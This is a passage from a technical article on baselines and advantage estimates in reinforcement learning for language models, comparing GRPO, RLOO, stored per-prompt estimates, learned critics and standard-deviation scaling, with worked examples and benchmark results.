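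Frémaux and colleagues call their signal a reward prediction error, while noting that it "requires no temporal prediction". They contrast it with TD learning, where errors average zero once the learner has finished learning its predictions, whereas in R-STDP useful learning can begin once the success signal averages zero. GRPO is closer to R-STDP, since its advantages average zero from the first group onwards. Their account supports a broad use of the term, but their signal still uses a stored expectation, a running average that is updated with each new reward. They don't explain how a brain would maintain a separate average for every stimulus.

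### Eight baselines compared

The table separates four properties that people often treat as one when they call a baseline a prediction. The batch mean is the average reward over all prompts in a training step. A prompt-level critic predicts reward from the prompt alone, while a bootstrapped critic predicts it at every token and is trained partly on its own later predictions.

| Baseline | Specific to the prompt | Independent of the own outcome | Available beforehand | Corrected by its errors |
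|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Running average of all rewards | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Batch mean | No | No | No | No |
| Group mean (GRPO) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Leave-one-out mean (RLOO) | Yes | Yes | Only if the others come first | No |
| Running estimate for each prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learned prompt-level critic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bootstrapped critic | Yes, and to the text so far | Yes | Yes | Yes, partly towards its own later predictions |

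The entries for independence assume that the grader scores each completion separately and that the trainer reads a stored or learned prediction before updating it with the new reward.

A baseline of zero is available before the outcome and independent of it, but it isn't meant to estimate anything. The running average that Williams described has three of the four properties, but it is a poor prediction for a prompt that is much easier or harder than usual. RLOO's baseline fully has only two of the properties, but it is often a much better estimate.

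### A running estimate for each prompt

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) modifies GRPO by storing an expected reward for every prompt. The method, SPO, then needs only one new completion each time a prompt is reused.

Before training, the model answers each prompt eight times, and the share of correct answers becomes the first estimate $\hat v$. The trainer stores this as evidence of success, $a$, and evidence of failure, $b$. Three correct answers out of eight give $a = 3$, $b = 5$ and $\hat v = 0.375$. When the prompt comes up in training, the model writes one completion and gets a reward $r$ of 0 or 1. The trainer subtracts the old estimate to get the advantage, and only then updates the evidence:

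$$A = r - \hat v_{\text{old}}, \qquad a \leftarrow \rho a + r, \qquad b \leftarrow \rho b + (1-r), \qquad \hat v = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The number $\rho$ makes older evidence count for less. It falls as the model changes, but stays between 0.875 and 0.96. If the new completion is correct and $\rho = 0.875$, the advantage is +0.625 and the estimate rises to $3.625/8 = 0.453$. We can write the same correction as

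$$\hat v = \hat v_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(r - \hat v_{\text{old}}), \qquad \eta = \frac{1}{\rho(a+b)+1}$$

with the old values of $a$ and $b$, which makes $\eta = 1/8$ here. As with Williams's running average, the same difference corrects the expectation and trains the policy, though SPO first rescales the advantages across the whole batch.

*Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (2026), which adopts this method, calls the group mean a "spatial" baseline and the stored estimate a "temporal" one. A temporal baseline is available before the model has written anything, so SPO also uses it to select training prompts, sampling them in proportion to $\sqrt{\hat v(1-\hat v)} + 0.05$. A prompt with an estimate of 0.5 comes up nearly four times as often as one with an estimate of 0.01. GRPO would have to sample a group for each prompt before it could select prompts this way.

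The stored estimate also lets the model learn from a failure on a hard prompt. With GRPO, the model can't do this when the group has no correct answers. In Xu and Ding's tests, the share of GRPO completions in groups with equal rewards rose from about 60% to over 80%. SPO also produced more near-zero advantages as training went on, but this was because its predictions were getting more accurate on prompts the model had mastered.

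The disadvantage is that a stored estimate can lag behind the model. Suppose the success rate jumps from 0.3 to 0.8 while the estimate is still 0.3. With $\eta = 1/8$, five more visits to the prompt bring the estimate to about 0.54 on average, only about halfway to the new value.

Xu and Ding trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve competition problems with the help of Python. GRPO and SPO each used 2,048 completions per step, divided among 256 prompts for GRPO and 2,048 for SPO. Over five benchmarks, the most common of 32 answers was correct 63.8% of the time with SPO and 60.4% with GRPO. The average accuracy of a single answer was almost the same, at 56.0% with SPO and 55.7% with GRPO. Since SPO also changes the scaling and the choice of prompts, we can't tell from this comparison how much the memory helped.

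The smaller SPO tests on one benchmark are more informative. Removing the stored estimate caused a severe drop in accuracy, and starting without the eight initial answers made early training unstable and the final result worse. SPO also beat A*-PO, a method that calculates an expected reward for each prompt once, before training, and never corrects it. A*-PO estimates the reward of an optimal policy, not of the current one, so the missing corrections may not be the only reason it did worse. Its baseline is still clearly a prediction, so correction by errors can't be part of what "prediction" means, although it is part of how Rescorla and Wagner explain learning.

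Storing the estimate also removes the need to wait for a whole group. This matters for AI agents, whose attempts at a task can take very different amounts of time. In *SPO++* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the trainer reads the estimate when it sends out a task and keeps it fixed until the result returns. The result then affects only the baselines of tasks sent out later. The trainer dates each result by the model version that produced it, so a slow task's result doesn't count as fresh evidence.

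This is literally a forecast, but the experiments don't show that the stricter timing improved learning. SPO++ beat SPO on two kinds of task, with its largest gain on text-based agent tasks, where an 800-million-parameter model's average reward over training was 0.722 with SPO++ and 0.532 with SPO. Ruan and colleagues also ran a shorter test with all the changes except a new way of normalizing advantages. The gain over SPO was then 2.3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 9.7 over three runs, which is far too uncertain to count as evidence. Adding the normalization brought another 10.7 points. The method also needs tasks to repeat, since it has no estimate for a new one.

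### A network that predicts from the prompt alone

A critic can make predictions for prompts it has never seen. *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic that reads only the prompt and predicts the probability $V$ that the model will answer correctly. The model then writes one completion, and every token in it gets the advantage $R - V$. This method, Sequence-Level PPO, keeps PPO's clipping but drops the predictions at later tokens, so there is no bootstrapping.

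The critic learns by minimizing the cross-entropy between its prediction and the result:

$$L = -R\log V - (1-R)\log(1-V)$$

A short calculation connects this with Rescorla and Wagner. If the network's final output is the log-odds $z$ of success, then $V = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = R - V$$

The error signal for the critic's output equals the advantage that trains the policy. For a correct answer at $V = 0.375$, both are +0.625. Updating the critic also changes weights it uses for other prompts, so success on one geometry problem may raise its prediction for a similar one.

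Wang and colleagues compared the methods on five mathematics benchmarks. GRPO sampled eight completions per prompt and SPPO one.

| Average score (%) | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.96 | 52.49 |
| PPO | 44.06 | 56.44 |
| RLOO | 46.15 | 57.02 |
| GRPO | 47.08 | 57.44 |
| SPPO | 48.06 | 58.11 |

SPPO scored slightly higher than GRPO, but it reached GRPO's best score 5.9 times as fast. The critic can also be much smaller than the model it helps train. A 1.5-billion-parameter critic raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score to 58.56%.

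The critic's predictions were not very accurate, though. Wang and colleagues compared them with the model's actual success rate on 200 prompts, using 64 attempts at each. The correlation was 0.64, but the critic predicted about 0.5 for prompts that the model almost never solved and about 0.8 for those it almost always solved. On a prompt that the model can't solve, every failure is expected, but a prediction of 0.5 gives each one an error of −0.5. A group of eight failures would have a mean reward of zero, which matches the model's true success rate on that prompt.

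SPPO's critic therefore makes predictions in advance and learns from its errors, but on some prompts it estimates the expected reward less accurately than a group mean, which does neither. Calling the critic's output a prediction and the group mean a statistic makes sense if we care about how each number is produced, but this distinction doesn't determine which is closer to the expected reward.

### A failed answer with a positive error

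Even an accurate expectation can give a wrong answer a positive error. *CoRPO* describes an example from training a model to judge which of two solutions to a coding problem is correct. The reward was 1 or 0.5 for preferring the right solution, depending on how clearly the model did so, and −1 or −2 for failing to. In one case the model preferred the wrong solution and got −1. The group mean was −1.125, so this judgment received an advantage of +0.125, and training made it more likely.

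In one batch from early in training, 18% of all completions were failures with positive advantages. With 0/1 rewards this can't happen, because a wrong answer gets 0 and the group mean is never below 0.

The paper calls this a fundamental limitation of GRPO. But if the exact expected reward were −1.125, a perfect critic would give the same error of +0.125. Any reward prediction error is positive when an outcome is bad but better than expected. Similarly, in Bayer and Glimcher's recordings from monkeys, the response to a given amount of water depended on how much the animal had recently received. If the rewards are meaningful, reinforcing a less serious failure is reasonable because it moves the model away from worse ones.

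The problem is real if the difference between −1 and −2 doesn't measure progress. A model might become less confident when it is wrong without getting any better at telling good code from bad. The fault would then be in the reward, and a more accurate prediction would not fix it.

*Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* links relative learning in people to choices that break the usual rules of rational decision-making. It reports a striatal signal that rose with the difference between the chosen and unchosen outcomes and fell with the difference people expected, which is the pattern of a prediction error for relative outcomes.

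CoRPO's remedy is to stop the baseline from falling below the lowest reward that counts as correct, which was zero in this task:

$$b = \max(0, \bar r)$$

The failed judgment then gets an advantage of −1. When the group mean is below zero, the baseline is a pass mark rather than an estimate of the expected reward, so a completion that does exactly as well as expected still gets a negative advantage.

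By our own reasoning, applying the same limit to the leave-one-out mean would leave the average update unchanged, because the baseline would still depend only on the other completions and Williams's proof would apply. CoRPO applies the limit to the group mean, which includes the completion's own reward, so the proof doesn't quite hold. Even so, most of the effect on training may come from the size and spread of individual updates rather than from a change in their average.

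GRPO scored about 1.5 percentage points higher than CoRPO on the kind of task used in training, for both coding and mathematics. CoRPO scored higher on the other kind of task, by 1.5 points when the model was trained on coding and tested on mathematics, but by only 0.2 points when it was trained on mathematics and tested on coding. The two test sets had 196 and 157 examples, so differences of this size are weak evidence that a pass mark trains a model better than an expectation does.

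## What does one error per completion leave out?

One error per completion doesn't show where in the completion the expected reward changed. GRPO and RLOO give every token the same advantage, so if the final answer is right, a slip in the algebra gets as much credit as the step that repaired it. Over many completions the misplaced credit cancels out, so the average update is still correct. But the noise in the updates can grow with completion length, and at least one developer has gone back to using a critic for very long tasks.

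### Why the average update is still correct

Williams described this problem in 1992 for the version of REINFORCE used on tasks with many steps and one final reward. The learner adds up the gradients from all the steps and multiplies the sum by the reward minus the baseline. Williams proved that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward, but the method was especially slow in simulations. He attributed this to its "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

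We can see why the average comes out right by splitting the advantage into TD errors, which add up to it when the values are exact. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of the log-probability of the token that the model adds to the text $s_t$. The average contribution of that token to the update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - V(x))\,g_t\big] = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}[\delta_k\,g_t] = \mathbb{E}[\delta_t\,g_t]$$

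On average, only the token's own TD error contributes to its gradient term. The earlier errors are already fixed when the model chooses the token, and $g_t$ averages zero over the possible choices, so their products with $g_t$ average zero. The later errors average zero whichever token the model chose, because an exact value is the average reward over all possible continuations.

In the earlier example, a model slipped in its algebra, corrected itself and got the right answer. The slip lowered the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.2, yet it received the same +0.625 advantage as the rest of the completion. But only one in five completions recovers from this slip, and the other four get −0.375. The slip's average advantage is therefore $0.2 \times 0.625 - 0.8 \times 0.375 = -0.175$, which is the sum of −0.3 for the slip itself and +0.125 for the good step before it. Every continuation of that good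 step inherits the same +0.125, so it doesn't favor one continuation over another.

### How the noise grows

Suppose a completion consists of 1,000 yes-or-no choices. The model makes each choice at random with probability 0.5, and a separate weight controls the log-odds of each. Only one choice matters: the reward is 1 if the model gets it right and 0 otherwise. The weight for that choice always moves by 0.25 in the right direction. The other 999 weights also move by 0.25, up or down at random. The variance of the update is 999 times the squared length of its average, so the trainer has to average about a thousand completions before the noise is no larger than the signal.

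A perfect critic would reduce the noise by an amount that depends on how the trainer uses it. If the critic only supplies a new baseline before each choice, as in PPO with $\lambda = 1$, it removes the noise from every choice after the decisive one, because by then it predicts the reward exactly. When the decisive choice is the 500th, this halves the noise. If the trainer instead gives each choice its own TD error, the noise disappears.

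Real language models are less extreme because they are nearly certain of most tokens, and a token with a probability of 0.999 has a gradient close to zero. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the variance of the REINFORCE update after $T$ actions is at most $CT$ if the expected squared gradient of a single action never exceeds $C$. This bound allows the noise to grow in proportion to length but doesn't prove that it will.

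Wei and colleagues also measured the noise in two simulated control tasks, using unscaled group-relative advantages. They divided the variance of the update by the squared magnitude of its average, a ratio they call the noise scale. When they lengthened the sequences 40-fold, from 5 to 200 actions, the noise scale rose 41-fold in one task (from 13 to 533) and 28-fold in the other (from 144 to 4,032).

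### Fresh completions from the middle

A trainer can estimate value partway through a completion in the same way as GRPO estimates the value of a prompt. In *VinePPO* (2024), the model writes several new continuations from intermediate points in a completion, and their average reward estimates the value of the text so far. The advantage of a step is the change between two such estimates:

$$\hat A_t = \hat V_{\text{MC}}(s_{t+1}) - \hat V_{\text{MC}}(s_t)$$

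At the last step, the actual reward replaces the first term. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that this method uses no critic. It still produces a quantity with the form of a TD error.

The drawback is the amount of sampling. With eight continuations from each point, the estimated effect of the algebra slip would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{8} + \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{8}} \approx 0.23$$

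The true effect is −0.3, so the slip would appear harmless about one time in seven. For a completion with only four steps, even this rough result takes 32 continuations, eight from the prompt and eight from each of the three intermediate points. With 64 continuations per point, the standard error falls to 0.08, but the model has to generate 256 continuations in total.

### Completions that begin the same way

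An ordinary GRPO group already contains some information of this kind when several completions begin with the same words. Sullivan and Koller (2025; published at ICML 2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO uses it. A process reward model scores the individual steps of a completion, whereas the graders discussed so far score only the whole.

In one of their examples, three of a group's six completions begin with the tokens J, K and L. Those three receive rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the others receive 0.5 each. The group mean is 0.417, so the unscaled advantages of the three are +0.583, −0.417 and −0.417. The gradient for the tokens JKL is the same in all three, because the tokens and their context are the same. GRPO therefore multiplies that gradient by the sum of the three advantages, −0.25. The result would be the same if each of the three had received their average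 advantage, −0.083, for those tokens. This average is the mean reward of the completions that begin with JKL, 0.333, minus the group mean.

In general, GRPO makes the same update as a method that scores each shared beginning by the average reward of the completions that start with it. The proof assumes that the trainer weights all tokens in a group equally, as DAPO does, and makes only one update per batch, so that clipping has no effect. The original GRPO does not meet the first assumption because it averages within each completion first, which makes a shared token count for less in a longer completion.

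Sullivan and Koller then checked how often completions in a group share beginnings of this kind. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with six completions per group, and all but 12 of 6,700 groups had some shared beginnings. With 36 completions per group, all 1,100 groups did. One shared token is enough for a group to count, so these figures are weaker evidence of overlap than they appear. The shared part did grow considerably during training, as accuracy leveled off.

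The theorem only redescribes the existing update, so it doesn't make GRPO less noisy. Once a completion differs from all the others, each of its remaining tokens still gets the completion's own advantage. The step-level scores compare the value after a step with the value of the prompt, not with the value just before the step, so they aren't TD errors, and a good step after a bad start can still have a negative score.

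#### Is there a flaw in GRPO?

Sullivan and Koller argue that their result exposes a flaw. The best completion in the example begins with JKL, but GRPO makes JKL less likely because the other two completions with that beginning failed. Three completions share these tokens, so the push is three times as large as it would be for one. When a shared beginning has a positive score, the same multiplication makes the model commit to it sooner and explore less. Their fix, $\lambda$-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of completions that share it. (This $\lambda$ stands for a set of completions and has nothing to do with the $\lambda$ in PPO.)

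I don't think the multiplication is a mistake in assigning credit. Common beginnings should count more because the update is supposed to estimate an average over what the model writes. At this point in training, completions that begin with JKL earn less reward on average than the rest. GRPO also makes the successful continuation after JKL more likely. Dividing by the count generally changes the direction of the average update, so it no longer follows the gradient of expected reward.

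The fix may still help with exploration, and the clearest evidence for it concerns exploration. In a small test, a language model chose left or right four times. One path earned 1, the other seven paths with the same first move earned −1, and the eight paths with the other first move earned 0.7. A model that chose at random would average −0.75 after the correct first move and 0.7 after the wrong one, so GRPO's credit is accurate but leads away from the best path. Over the last 50 of 250 training steps, GRPO never took that path in any of five runs, whereas $\lambda$-GRPO took it 75% of the time.

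Sullivan and Koller also compared the methods on five mathematics benchmarks, with and without the KL penalty:

| Average accuracy (%) | Before training | GRPO | $\lambda$-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters, no penalty | 51.8 | 48.4 | 55.8 |
| Qwen, with penalty | 51.8 | 53.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, no penalty | 8.1 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Llama, with penalty | 8.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

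In the run with the largest gain, GRPO made the model worse than before training, so much of the gain comes from avoiding that decline. Some of the benchmarks are also small, with uncertainties up to nine percentage points. On the validation problems, $\lambda$-GRPO beat GRPO's best accuracy in all four comparisons and needed fewer than half as many steps on average.

### A critic that sees the answer

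A critic can estimate the value at every token without extra completions, but it may predict badly. Venkatraman and colleagues make its job easier by showing it information that the model in training can't see, such as the correct answer. They call this critic a privileged value function. If $z$ is the extra information, the advantage of the token chosen after $s_t$ is

$$\hat A_t = R - \hat V_\phi(s_t, z)$$

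The average update remains correct as long as $z$ doesn't depend on which token the model chooses next. A reference solution, the other completions in the group and their rewards all satisfy this condition, but the completion's own later tokens and reward don't. RLOO's leave-one-out mean is also a privileged value estimate, based only on the other completions' rewards and not on the text.

In sudoku, for example, a critic given the solved grid can lower its prediction to nearly zero as soon as the model enters a wrong digit. Later moves then get little blame for the failure. The moves before the mistake still get blamed in that completion, because the method doesn't bootstrap ($\lambda = 1$), either in computing the advantages or in training the critic.

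Venkatraman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three kinds of task, with two or three runs for each method. The critic began as a copy of the model and had only 20 updates of its own before the main training.

| Task | What the critic could see | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning puzzles, groups of eight | Correct answer | Both critics beat the group mean, and the privileged one was slightly better |
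| Predicting a program's input or output, groups of four | The other three completions and their rewards | The ordinary critic was slightly worse than the group mean, and the privileged one was better |
| Sudoku, one cell per turn, groups of four | Solved grid | The ordinary critic was worse than the group mean, and the privileged one was best |

The privileged critic also beat the ordinary one on the reasoning puzzles when the model wrote one completion per prompt. Its largest advantage was in sudoku, where an ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to judge whether a half-filled grid is still correct.

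The comparison with the group mean isn't entirely fair because the critics needed extra hardware. The sudoku runs used six eight-GPU machines with a critic and four without. The comparison between the two critics is more reliable because they used the same amount of computing power.

#### Mixing the critic with the group

Venkatraman and colleagues also tried a cheaper way to protect training from a bad critic. Their method, TETHER, mixes the critic's prediction with the leave-one-out mean:

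$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\,b_i^{\text{LOO}} + \rho\,\hat V_\phi(s_t)$$

The weight $\rho$ starts at zero, so the critic has no influence at first. After each batch, the trainer calculates which value of $\rho$ would have best predicted the rewards and moves $\rho$ towards it for the next batch. Using the new value on the same batch would let a completion's reward affect its own baseline.

TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks. Compared with the group mean, it did better on the reasoning puzzles and formal mathematical proofs, about as well on the programs, and worse on sudoku. The sudoku result is odd because $\rho$ rose highest there, meaning that the critic eventually became a good predictor. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that an ordinary critic harms training early, before it has learned much, and that the model never fully recovers.

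In one of their smaller experiments, lowering $\lambda$ in the advantages from 1 to 0.999888 clearly improved the results on the reasoning puzzles, which is a reason not to dismiss bootstrapping. The weight of the final reward shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ for each token in between, so a small change in $\lambda$ has a large effect over a long response. With this setting, the final reward keeps 40% of its weight at the first token of an 8,192-token response, and the critic's later predictions make up the rest. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a common choice in PPO, a reward 100 tokens away keeps only 0.6%. Earlier studies that found $\lambda = 1$ best, including the one by Ahmadian and colleagues, compared it with values far below 0.999888.

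### A critic or a larger batch?

Averaging more completions also reduces noise, so a critic should matter most when the batch is small. Wei and colleagues tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Their account depends on how closely an update points in the direction of the true gradient. They measure this by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. For a batch of $B$ completions, the expected cosine is approximately

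$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Here $\nu$ is the noise scale, and $c$ is the cosine for the average update. A larger batch reduces the effect of $\nu$ but can't raise the cosine above $c$. Unscaled GRPO has $c = 1$, because its average update points in exactly the right direction. A critic usually lowers $\nu$, but bootstrapping from inaccurate predictions also lowers $c$.

Suppose GRPO has a noise scale of 4,000, while PPO has a noise scale of 1,000 and a $c$ of 0.8. With 256 completions per batch, the expected cosine is 0.36 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. With 16,384 completions, it is 0.78 for PPO and 0.90 for GRPO. The two methods have the same expected cosine at about 4,300 completions per batch.

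The experiments covered three settings:

- In the control tasks, a small network balanced a simulated pendulum or made a two-legged simulated animal, HalfCheetah, run. Each attempt lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions, with one reward at the end.
- A 3-billion-parameter language model solved mathematics problems in responses of up to 4,096 tokens.
- A 4-billion-parameter model worked as an agent in a computer terminal, for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens.

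Wei and colleagues set $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha T)$ for a response of length $T$, so a smaller $\alpha$ means more bootstrapping. At the first token of a long response, the final reward has a weight of 0.005% when $\alpha = 0.1$, 14% when $\alpha = 0.5$ and 51% when $\alpha = 1.5$. The table gives the batch size at which GRPO caught up with each version of PPO.

| Task | Heavy bootstrapping ($\alpha = 0.1$) | Lighter ($\alpha = 0.5$) | Lightest ($\alpha = 1.5$) |
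|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO ahead at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | Level from 16,384 | PPO still ahead at 16,384 |
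| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Level from 256 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |
| Mathematics | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
| Terminal agents | Not tested | Level at 2,048 | Level at 2,048 |

The pattern mostly fits the theory. When attempts are longer, GRPO generally needs larger batches to catch up with PPO. Once the batch is large enough, PPO with heavy bootstrapping usually does worse than GRPO, while PPO with lighter bootstrapping usually still matches or beats it.

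With language models, the differences were modest. With a batch of 4, the best version of PPO averaged 43.0% on five mathematics benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 40.3%. With a batch of 4,096, GRPO and the two lighter versions of PPO all scored about 48%, and heavily bootstrapped PPO scored 46.9%. On the terminal tasks, GRPO scored 32.9% with a batch of 512, and the two versions of PPO scored 37.5% and 38.8%. With a batch of 2,048, all three scored about 39%.

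The terminal results are the least certain, because each comes from a single training run. Part of PPO's lead there may also come from a greater variety of tasks, since each PPO batch contained one attempt at each of 128 tasks, while each GRPO batch contained 16 attempts at each of eight tasks. In mathematics and the control tasks, Wei and colleagues checked other group sizes and found that few of them would have made GRPO's updates much more accurate.

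#### What the critic contributed

In the control tasks, Wei and colleagues also ran PPO without bootstrapping ($\lambda = 1$). Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was within 0.004 of the most lightly bootstrapped version's at every batch size, so the benefit in these tasks came almost entirely from having a separate expectation at each step. The same may not hold for language models, since Wei and colleagues didn't run this test on them and a small amount of bootstrapping helped in Venkatraman and colleagues' reasoning puzzles.

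Better predictions also don't always lead to better training. Wei and colleagues used privileged critics in their main experiments, and in mathematics they compared a privileged critic with an ordinary one. By the last token of a response, the privileged critic explained 97% of the variation in reward and the ordinary critic 53%. Yet the models trained with them differed by at most 0.3 percentage points in their average score across the five benchmarks. The critics were almost equally accurate near the start of a response, where knowing the answer does little to predict whether the model will find it. In sudoku, a critic can use the solved grid to detect a wrong digit at once, which may be why the privileged critic helped much more there.

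Whether a critic is worth using depends on the compute budget. For terminal agents, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512, and needed an estimated 91 hours of GPU time instead of 342. Training the critic beforehand adds about 50 hours, but PPO would still need much less time than GRPO. With a batch of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO's scores in 18% to 29% less computing time.

### Why GLM-5.2 went back to a critic

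The Chinese company Z.ai faced a more basic problem with its open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, says that Z.ai trained earlier GLM models with GRPO. The new model's tasks ran so long that the developers had to divide each attempt into pieces, which they couldn't easily average, so they switched to PPO, whose critic evaluates each attempt separately.

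The group mean estimates the value of a prompt because every completion in the group starts from that prompt. Later parts of a completion start from whatever the model has done so far, which differs from one completion to the next. Averaging the rewards of these parts wouldn't estimate the value of any one starting point, whereas a critic can make a separate prediction for each.

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SAO, a critic-based method in which the model attempts each task only once, and gives two further reasons for abandoning groups. Some environments allow only one attempt from a given starting point, so there is no group of rewards to average. Dropping groups also lets training use finished attempts without waiting for slower ones, which reduces the mismatch between the model that made an attempt and the newer version trained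 on it.

Z.ai used SAO again for GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. SemiAnalysis quotes the company as saying that this model, announced in August 2026, has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from later training. Z.ai also trained it on more tasks and more kinds of tasks, so its gains aren't evidence about the critic in particular.

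## Is it still a prediction error after division by the standard deviation?

A scaled advantage is still a kind of prediction error, but it is measured relative to the spread of rewards in the group instead of in units of reward. Dopamine neurons also adjust their responses to the spread of rewards an animal expects, so the division alone doesn't rule out the comparison with dopamine. However, the animal learns the expected spread beforehand, whereas GRPO estimates it from a few completions, including the one it is scoring. The division also changes what training maximizes, because it gives some prompts more weight than others.

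### Scaled advantages with 0/1 rewards

Let $\hat p$ be the share of correct completions in a group, which with 0/1 rewards is also the group mean. A share $\hat p$ of the rewards lies $1-\hat p$ above the mean, and the rest lie $\hat p$ below it. The variance is therefore

$$\sigma^2 = \hat p\,(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\hat p)\,\hat p^2 = \hat p(1-\hat p)$$

Dividing the advantages of correct and wrong completions by $\sigma$ gives

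$$A^{+} = \frac{1-\hat p}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}}, \qquad A^{-} = \frac{-\hat p}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives these formulas for the model's true success rate, and *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) gives them for the success rate within the sampled group. Both versions omit the small constant $\varepsilon$.

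| Correct in a group of eight | Unscaled: correct | Unscaled: wrong | $\sigma$ | Scaled: correct | Scaled: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +0.625 | −0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Within a group, dividing by the standard deviation changes only the length of the update. In a group of eight, it doubles every advantage when four completions are correct and triples them when one or seven are. Mroueh points out that GRPO reinforces successes more than it penalizes failures when success is rare, and does the reverse when success is common. The division doesn't cause this, because when one completion in eight is correct, its advantage is seven times the size of a wrong one's with or without the division.

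It also removes the difference between RLOO and GRPO. Each RLOO advantage is $G/(G-1)$ times the unscaled GRPO advantage, so the standard deviation of the RLOO advantages is larger by the same factor, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{\frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i-\bar r)}{\frac{G}{G-1}\,\sigma} = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

In the group with three correct completions, a correct completion has an RLOO advantage of 0.714 and the standard deviation of the eight RLOO advantages is 0.553, so the scaled advantage is again 1.29. Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025) prove this equivalence in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* and use scaled RLOO to train models that search for proteins and quantum circuits. After scaling, it makes no difference whether the baseline includes the completion's own reward, although the divisor is still calculated using that reward.

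### A different objective

Suppose the group is so large that $\hat p$ is practically equal to the true success rate $p$. The average update for one prompt is then

$$\mathbb{E}_y\!\left[\frac{r-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

The first step uses REINFORCE with a baseline, which applies because the square root is the same for every completion of the prompt. The second uses the chain rule, since the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore changes the training objective from the success rate $p$ to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which is steepest when $p$ is near 0 or 1.

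A small gain in the success rate $p$ therefore counts $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times as much as it would without the division. This weight is 2 at a success rate of 0.5, 3.3 at 0.1 and 10 at 0.01. Raising the success rate on one prompt from 0.01 to 0.04 counts as much as raising it on another from 0.5 to 0.6.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derived this objective, along with an exact version for groups of any size. They also showed that dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation roughly maximizes the log-odds of success, and that training only on the correct completions roughly maximizes the logarithm of the success rate. All these objectives increase with $p$, so raising $p$ on a single prompt improves every one of them, but they differ in how much weight they give to progress on one prompt relative to another.

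Davis and Recht don't know why the arcsine would be a good choice, and see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to the plain success rate. In *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) treat GRPO as RLOO with $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ in place of the success rate, and identify this function as the variance-stabilizing transformation, a standard statistical tool. The standard error of a group mean depends on $p$, but on the arcsine scale it is about $1/\sqrt{G}$ unless $p$ is very close to 0 or 1. Scaled GRPO therefore weights progress on a prompt roughly by how easy that progress would be to detect in a sample of fixed size. This explains what the objective measures, but it isn't an obvious reason to train a model to maximize it.

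#### Does the choice affect the final model?

Davis and Recht argue that a sufficiently flexible model would maximize any of these objectives by always answering correctly. The choice of objective could still affect how the model learns to do so.

A KL penalty complicates this argument, because the model then has to trade reward against staying close to its reference copy. Without the division, the best policy has odds of success $e^{1/\beta}$ times those of the reference copy, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With the division, Mroueh's analysis gives a factor of

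$$e^{1/\left(\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)}$$

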